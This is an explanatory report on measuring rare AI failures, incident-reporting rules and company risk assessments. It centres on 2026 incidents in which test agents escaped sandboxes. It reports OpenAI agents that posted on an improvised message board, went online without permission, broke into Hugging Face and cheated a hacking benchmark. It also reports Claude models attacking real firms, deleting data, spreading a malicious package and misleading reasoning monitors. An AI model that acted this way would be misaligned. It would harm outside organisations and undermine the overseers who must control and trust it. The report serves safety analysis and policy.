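Suppose a developer replays a million conversations and finds no case of some dangerous behaviour. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) and falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 3 in a million here. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

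If a test of a million conversations finds no cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 per million. If people then hold a billion conversations with the model, that limit allows up to about 3,000 cases. That many would hardly matter for a fault such as calculator hacking, but would matter a great deal if each were a working plan for a biological weapon.

Now suppose the behaviour occurs once in 10 million conversations. A billion conversations would contain about 100 cases, but a replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of including any. The developer would need to replay 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 cases.

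Finding an unknown fault takes more cases than counting a known one, because the fault must first be recognised. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten different new faults. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, this gave an upper limit of 2.86 per 100,000 on the rate of any new fault, nearly seven times what the rule of three would give. The audit found nothing new, but a fault just under that limit could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

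The limits also apply only to conversations like those in the sample. A careful attacker could keep their messages out of the replay by refusing to share data or by using the API.

One remedy is to replay more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a behaviour can occur only in conversations about laboratory work, which make up 1% of the total. A million clean replies drawn from that 1% would put an upper bound of 3 per million on the rate there, and so 3 per 100 million across all conversations. This bound is 100 times tighter for the same computation, but it fails if the behaviour also occurs in conversations the developer didn't think to include. Williams and colleagues propose such sampling for future versions, alongside tests aimed directly at rare dangers.

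### Extrapolating from near misses

Anthropic had proposed another way round the problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A model can give different answers to the same question, so a question that it refuses 9,999 times might get a dangerous answer on the next try. The paper calls the chance of such an answer the question's "elicitation probability". Even a test in which every answer was safe can show which questions came closest to getting a dangerous one, and how close they came.

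The highest elicitation probability in a sample rises as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues found that the rise is often regular. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above a given level falls roughly in a straight line as the level rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

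In practice, if *p* is the chance that the worst question in a set gets a dangerous answer, each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides −log *p* by about the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 10⁻⁶ for 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, *p* is about 0.2% for 10,000 questions and 1.7% for 100,000. Somebody who found the worst of those 100,000 questions and asked it 60 times could expect a dangerous answer, though the developer had almost certainly seen none in testing.

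Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

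A factor of ten is much larger than the median error of 1.5 in OpenAI's replay, but the two methods estimate different things. OpenAI estimates how often a fairly common fault will occur among ordinary users. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether any of a very large number of questions would get past a model's protections, which can't be determined by replay when the sample contains no failures.

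The extrapolation rests on only ten questions, so an unusual sample can make it inaccurate. A model wrote the questions, and real attackers change theirs when an attempt fails. To keep costs down, the researchers mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, and checked less extensively whether the model gave useful instructions in any wording. The largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many questions as the test, and forecasting for billions of conversations would mean extrapolating much further. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past use, so that its questions are more like those users will ask.

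*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that can estimate the probability of rarer behaviours, but with less realistic prompts than replayed conversations. It splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce long answers, 10% of those produce very long ones, and 10% of those produce extremely long ones, then extremely long answers have a probability of 1 in 1,000. At each stage the method searches among variations of the prompts that got through the previous stage, so it needs as few as 200 answers in total. The paper applies it to 12 models to estimate the chance of runaway answers that waste computing power. But the method generates its prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed considerably with the choice of that model. Eshra and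 colleagues say their figures can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but not as rates in real use.

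## Incident records, reporting duties and the agent incidents of 2026

A replay of a million conversations will probably miss something that happens once in ten million. People often learn of such rare events only when they cause an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed an unfamiliar kind of incident, in which their AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Some of the break-ins had gone unnoticed for months. Incident lists based on news reports could not have included these incidents before the companies disclosed them, and it is unclear whether Europe's incident-reporting law covers them.

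### Counting incidents from the news

The best-known public collections of AI incidents depend heavily on the press. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, and its editors group reports about the same event. They accept alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to summarise and label them. It separates incidents, in which harm has happened, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.

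One hazard entry in the OECD's monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, covers news stories about a risk report from Anthropic. The company had described a stronger model that it would not release and had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment. The monitor's AI-written explanation is that harm was plausible but had not occurred. The OECD cautions that the monitor's content does not represent its official views. Anthropic would have one fewer hazard entry if it had not published the report.

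Counts like these don't show how often AI use leads to an incident. Suppose a database lists 100 incidents one year and 200 the next. If people also used AI twice as much, the risk per use stayed the same. If journalists also became twice as likely to write about such events, the risk per use halved. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects, which can alert them to a danger but can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many patients didn't report theirs.

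Incidents that victims don't notice are a bigger gap. When Anthropic traced its agents' break-ins, the two organisations it managed to reach had not detected them. Journalists could not have written about those cases until Anthropic disclosed them.

### What developers must report

Developers hold records that journalists never see, so lawmakers have started to require reports directly from developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets out how to comply. The table gives the code's deadlines, from the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, alongside those of two American states.

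| Rules | What the developer reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | As above | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | As above | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | As above | 15 days |
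| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The first European report needs only the basic facts, such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. An analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved, can follow. The developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

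The code also connects incidents to risk assessment. Before releasing a model, a developer sends the AI Office a report arguing that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if a serious incident or near miss materially undermines that argument, even if the incident involved only a similar model. In principle, a break-in by one company's agent could oblige another company to reconsider its own model.

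According to Latham & Watkins, the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report deaths and serious damage to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The European Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

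California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a critical safety incident as harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its files, or a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, but must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar duty for the whole United States, also with a 15-day limit. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

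Very little of this information reaches the public. The European reports go to officials, and California exempts its reports from public records requests. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year, but the first is not due until 2027. Officials may not discuss enforcement either. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this, and a state department would not say whether it was investigating.

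All these deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident or has good reason to suspect one. They don't shorten the time it takes to notice an incident, which accounted for most of the delay in the incidents of 2026.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that the company never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

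OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces the incident back to May. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal service that stores software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had set up many of these agents to work alone, but they began using the service as a message board. On 26 May one of them reached the internet without permission.

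An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know its significance. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

Agents broke into Hugging Face over the next few days. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the following day. That was 69 days after the first note on the message board and 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access. By then, Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the intrusion. The agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no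 effect on its customers' data.

Better monitoring might have shortened the delay. OpenAI uses AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that the monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate relies on hindsight, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at catching this type of behaviour.

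In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the German policy researcher Küsters doubts that monitors would work as well in practice. Investigators can easily recognise suspicious reasoning once they know which run to read, but a monitor that checks millions of runs raises so many false alarms that staff may not act on the real one. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Whether staff can keep this up depends on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI's account doesn't give.

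### Anthropic searches its own logs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents involving six runs. The earliest dated from April.

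In every case, Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of text on a practice network. Its instructions described the network as a simulation with no internet connection. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online.

The first search missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, and found a fourth incident among them. That break-in happened in January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The discovery brought the total to seven runs.

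Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
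| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, then stopped |

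Neither six runs in 141,006 nor seven in 481 million gives a useful failure rate, because the runs differed in model, task and opportunity, as BTW Media pointed out about the first figure. The first works out to about one in 23,500 and the second to about one in 69 million, a difference of a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same events. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no comparable chance to break into anything.

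A more useful figure is how often a model causes harm when it has the chance. Anthropic measured this with a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within its permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these results carry over to the real world, partly because the newer models harmed others only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

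The wide search may also have missed incidents because Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing was real. The wide search did find the Mythos 5 run again, but a similar argument in another run could have misled it.

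### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude's instructions had ruled out internet access, and in its reasoning Claude mostly treated the systems it found as part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

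It later withdrew much of this account. Anthropic's researchers had restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to judge the systems real.

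Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic called biased reasoning. It also found that the model had acted recklessly, meaning it was willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

The newest model's decision to stop the attack may have been luck, because it continued on most attempts when researchers reran it from the same points. Opus 4.7 had recognised the company as real but assumed it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

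A developer can learn what happened from one transcript, but it needs repeated runs to tell whether the model tends to behave that way. Here, repeated runs showed that the model was partly at fault. Anthropic could have fixed a purely operational fault by disconnecting the machines, but fixing the model also required new tests and training.

### Harm without an attacker

In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents harmed outsiders as a by-product of trying to complete a task. Threat models for misuse start with a person who wants to cause harm, and threat models for loss of control have often started with an AI system that causes harm on purpose, so neither describes these incidents.

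OpenAI found that its agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, ExploitGym. Before the incident, none of the company's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face intrusion. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. But some had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of the intended solution. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, and the extra effort didn't raise their scores.

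The message board made this worse because agents adopted goals from each other. One agent paused to consider whether an action against Hugging Face was authorised, then went ahead after another posted an instruction to proceed. Some agents declined to take part, which suggests that the same model can behave quite differently depending on what it reads first. A test of one agent working alone would not have revealed this behaviour.

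The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticised Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment on similar grounds, because its threat model for dangerous autonomous behaviour covered intentional harm and excluded honest mistakes. He argued that the events at OpenAI had mostly involved incidental harm, and that ruling out a list of deliberate acts does not rule out everything else. The assessment covered events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic knew about its own incidents, but better records would not have fixed a threat model that excluded incidental harm.

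Anthropic had already seen milder versions of the same behaviour. Mythos Preview, for example, once searched for users' credentials during a task. The company therefore considers these incidents more severe cases of a known problem, and says they changed its view of how bad the consequences could be. It had no warning from its pre-release tests, because none combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added a test that does. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

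It is less clear how far the risk extends beyond hacking tests. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's records give some reason for caution, because its agents first set up the message board during training. In another case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package broke into the original and copied it. However, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could cut attacks on infrastructure in its hacking test more than a hundredfold. People who use released models have protections that the agents in these incidents lacked.

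### Testing as a source of incidents

Developers test models before release to find dangers while few people are exposed to them. In these cases, the tests exposed outsiders to danger. In a hacking test, developers tell the model to attack something, often with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic accepts in its July account that this is safe only if the test environment contains the model.

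The company and its partner could have checked for internet access beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran. Anthropic now wants test environments, including those of outside suppliers, to meet the same security standards as any other system that runs its models. OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened the isolation of its research systems, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

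Government testers have had a similar problem. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so better isolation would not have been a simple fix. Testing on a closed network is safer but less like real use. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how much risk to accept for more realistic tests.

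In these incidents, Mythos 5 treated the real world as a test and caused harm there. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the reverse, that a model will recognise a test. Developers may make this mistake more likely by often telling models that their surroundings are simulated, although Anthropic's investigation did not find a single root cause. None of the four exercises clearly stated which systems were in bounds, and doing so would probably have helped.

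### The European response

The European Union was preparing to enforce its rules on advanced models when the companies disclosed the incidents. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission could interview the companies' staff during investigations. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). By early September it had sent its first requests for information to selected developers, whom it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

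On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific advisers on AI systems that escape control, according to its list of the panel's activities. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

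These requests were an early step. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaching the AI Act.

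The main obstacle is Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Küsters therefore thinks the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the main model was unreleased and OpenAI was testing it internally. He adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of models already on the market.

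Others read the Act more broadly. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Apollo Research argues that any deployment ends the exemption, including deployment inside the developer's company. That reading would cover a model that staff use for their daily work, but perhaps not one that has only been tested. The code of practice calls for reports on incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include testing, but the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act.

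A case against OpenAI might also be easier to bring than the exemption suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, and OpenAI's first disclosure contrasted it with a "pre-release" model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the Commission could argue that its conduct fell under the rules even if the experimental model's did not. A case against Anthropic looks harder, because the break-ins happened in tests that the company regularly runs before release.

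The code would have made little difference to how quickly outsiders heard about Anthropic's first three incidents. Anthropic identified them on 24 July, so a five-day limit would have run out on 29 July, the day before it published them. The reporting duty matters more for companies that would prefer to say nothing. Küsters points out that everything the public knows about the Hugging Face incident depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face being willing to disclose it. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. He wants the Commission to specify how developers should report serious incidents that happen before a model reaches the market.

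## How company risk assessments use the evidence, 2025 to 2026

An incident changes a company's safety decisions only if someone works out how it affects the company's view of risk. In 2026 Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, which rate the danger from all its models together. Three of the four ratings were higher in the second report, in August, than in February, partly because of failures the company had learned about in between.

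### What the policies require

Companies' written policies give evidence from use a fairly small role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, which evidence from use is well suited to finding.

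The scores cover only written promises, so a company may do more than its score suggests. But the wording matters legally, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own policy. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, which would make a violation hard to prove.

Companies usually start a new risk assessment when they have a new model. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI assesses each frontier model before release. It reassesses an existing model if OpenAI changes how people can use it so much that the earlier assessment no longer applies. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on early-warning tests, meant to alert the company before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and provides for reviewing the safety argument after release.

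Under the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Neither rule covers a surge in misuse of an older model, or a serious incident. The European code of practice goes further and calls for an update when an incident undermines the developer's case. Anthropic published its August report two weeks after disclosing break-ins by its agents, but only because a report was due.

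At Anthropic and OpenAI, the senior managers who judge whether a warning from real use is serious enough to act on also run the business that the warning could harm. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rival models would pose the risk anyway. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

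Each company's criteria determine whether an unforeseen danger can become a new threat model. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be severe, measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Flattery that harms users over several weeks would be unlikely to qualify, no matter how many cases appeared. Companies also disagree about which risks to track. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list five months later.

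Anthropic's policy names four threat models as a minimum, so the company can add others. It has not added hacking, although hacking makes up most of the misuse it has described in detail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a post on a security blog, points out that the company's report has no chapter or rating for cyberattacks, even though they drove more of its changes than anything else. There was therefore no hacking rating for Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts to change. thezvi finds the omission odd, but accepts that there is an argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough. After the February report, a commentary called *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked for a section on "Risks Not Considered", in which the company would explain such choices.

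The policies keep changing. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and by July Anthropic had revised the new version four more times. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now lists the measures it will take on its own, and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry that it does not commit to following alone. The new policy is stricter about evidence in one way, because each report must disclose notable cases in which the company's safeguards differed from how it had described them.

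Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. When a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, thezvi expects developers to rewrite the threshold, but argues that they should honour it.

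### From clean records to a risk rating

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cover the same four kinds of catastrophe.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models undermine an organisation that relies on them | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low | Low |
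| AI helps people make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI helps people make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic doesn't assign probabilities to these words, and thezvi doubts that anyone has strictly defined the line between "very low" and "low". This weakness is common, as Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

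The first rating in the table depends most on evidence from use. In February, Anthropic called this risk sabotage, meaning that a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with those systems or the organisation's decisions in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The definition leaves out more common faults. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage (2025) excluded sycophancy, so a repeat of OpenAI's problem with sycophancy would not affect the rating.

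Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, gives the full reasoning. The table simplifies the steps and adds the main kind of evidence for each.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Earlier models, including Opus 4.5, did a great deal of work inside and outside the company, some of it high-stakes | Use |
| If one of them had consistently pursued dangerous goals, people would probably have seen warning signs | Judgement, supported by tests |
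| Nobody saw significant warning signs | Use |
| Opus 4.6 resembles Opus 4.5 in training and ability, so it probably has similar goals | Tests and knowledge of the training |
| Simulated scenarios, inspection of the model's internal workings and monitoring of early use found no dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 | Mostly tests, some use |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Tests |
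| Security and monitoring would deal with most of the remaining risk | Internal use and tests |
| The risk is very low but not negligible | Judgement |

The argument starts from years of real use, which are reassuring only if people would have noticed a model with dangerous goals. Anthropic supports this assumption with experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave. These models misbehaved inconsistently, and those that had learned to lie about certain subjects usually admitted it when pressed. One model readily revealed its hidden objective until researchers gave it intensive extra training. These results suggest that people would notice a misaligned model, although the experiments mostly used models weaker than Opus 4.6.

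Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.5 score the company's training environments, from 0 to 100, for how likely they were to encourage a model to seek power. No environment scored above 18, except for a few where the grading failed. This tests the training and depends on one Claude model's judgement about how the next one will learn.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could not use this argument to show that all its future models would be safe. The argument requires a similar earlier model that was not dramatically less capable, and a record of wide use without serious warning signs. It could also fail if a model behaved well for months to avoid being caught. Anthropic considered this very unlikely unless smaller failures came first.

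The claim that the models were similar soon became harder to defend, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview separately in April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Three days later, the company corrected the document to say that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

By August the analysis focused on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used both heavily but that the company had no plans to release Model 2. Model 2 had no record of outside use, so the company had to rely on internal use and what it knew about earlier models.

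Anthropic also reorganised the argument into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a claim-by-claim guide to the report, calls this the most important claim, since many of the others conclude that a danger is unlikely because nobody has seen it. If a model could hide its behaviour, problems would be detected less often, and a clean record would be weak evidence that it was safe.

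That assumption may weaken as models improve. In its assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, openly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. But it also ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks and controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The monitoring results are therefore weaker evidence than the same results would be for a model that was bad at hiding its behavior.

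### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating, citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The agent incidents became public after the report's cut-off date, but the policy allows a report to include newer information. Anthropic added that its own arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

Anthropic accepted the argument but departed from its conclusion, which makes sense because the incidents were new evidence about whether the company would notice a model behaving dangerously. The Next Web, however, describes the increase as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence. Anthropic found the break-ins only because it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. An argument that depends on Anthropic noticing such behavior should therefore carry less weight, even if nobody can say exactly which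 step has failed. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the break-in at Hugging Face had also made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would not arise without deliberate training.

Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts for one of the incidents, the British government's test of Mythos 5, which rud.is considers the main reason for the increase. Senior people at the company had argued both for and against the change.

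thezvi believes that "very low" was never available. Anthropic's eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, in which someone tampers with a model's training, is low. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so on Anthropic's own account it must be at least low. That is correct if "low" means the same thing in both places. He would be inclined to call the overall risk medium.

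### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

The weapons rating rose because of a fault in a safeguard. Anthropic pays outside vendors for people to talk to its models and judge the answers, and it uses their feedback in training. In May 2025 it began to release models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms used to collect this feedback.

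About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Vendors had vetted these workers, but Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat models. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use that turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no alert reached a reviewer. Bug bounties and professional attackers would not have found this fault, because they test whether someone can trick a running classifier. Anthropic had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

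Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

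Yet Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" in February, and kept the higher rating in August. The review estimates whether anyone used this gap to do harm. The rating also has to cover gaps that nobody has found, and Anthropic said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company had thought there was a 5% chance that some group of users had access without classifiers, and that such a gap had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack. Its estimate of the risk from gaps was therefore 1 in 20,000. It now finds one gap and, after a review, lowers its estimate of the chance that this gap led to an attack to 1 in 10,000. But it also raises its estimate of the chance that another gap exists to 30%, which adds 3 in 10,000. The total is 4 in 10,000, eight times its earlier estimate, although nobody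 has found any misuse.

Anthropic had some reason to expect other gaps. In April, an outside tip led it to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

The review was also less thorough for red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker would have been hardest to spot. Anthropic says that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous information, so an attacker's requests would not have looked suspicious. Staff read a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, so if one had come from an attacker, they had about an 8% chance of reading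 it.

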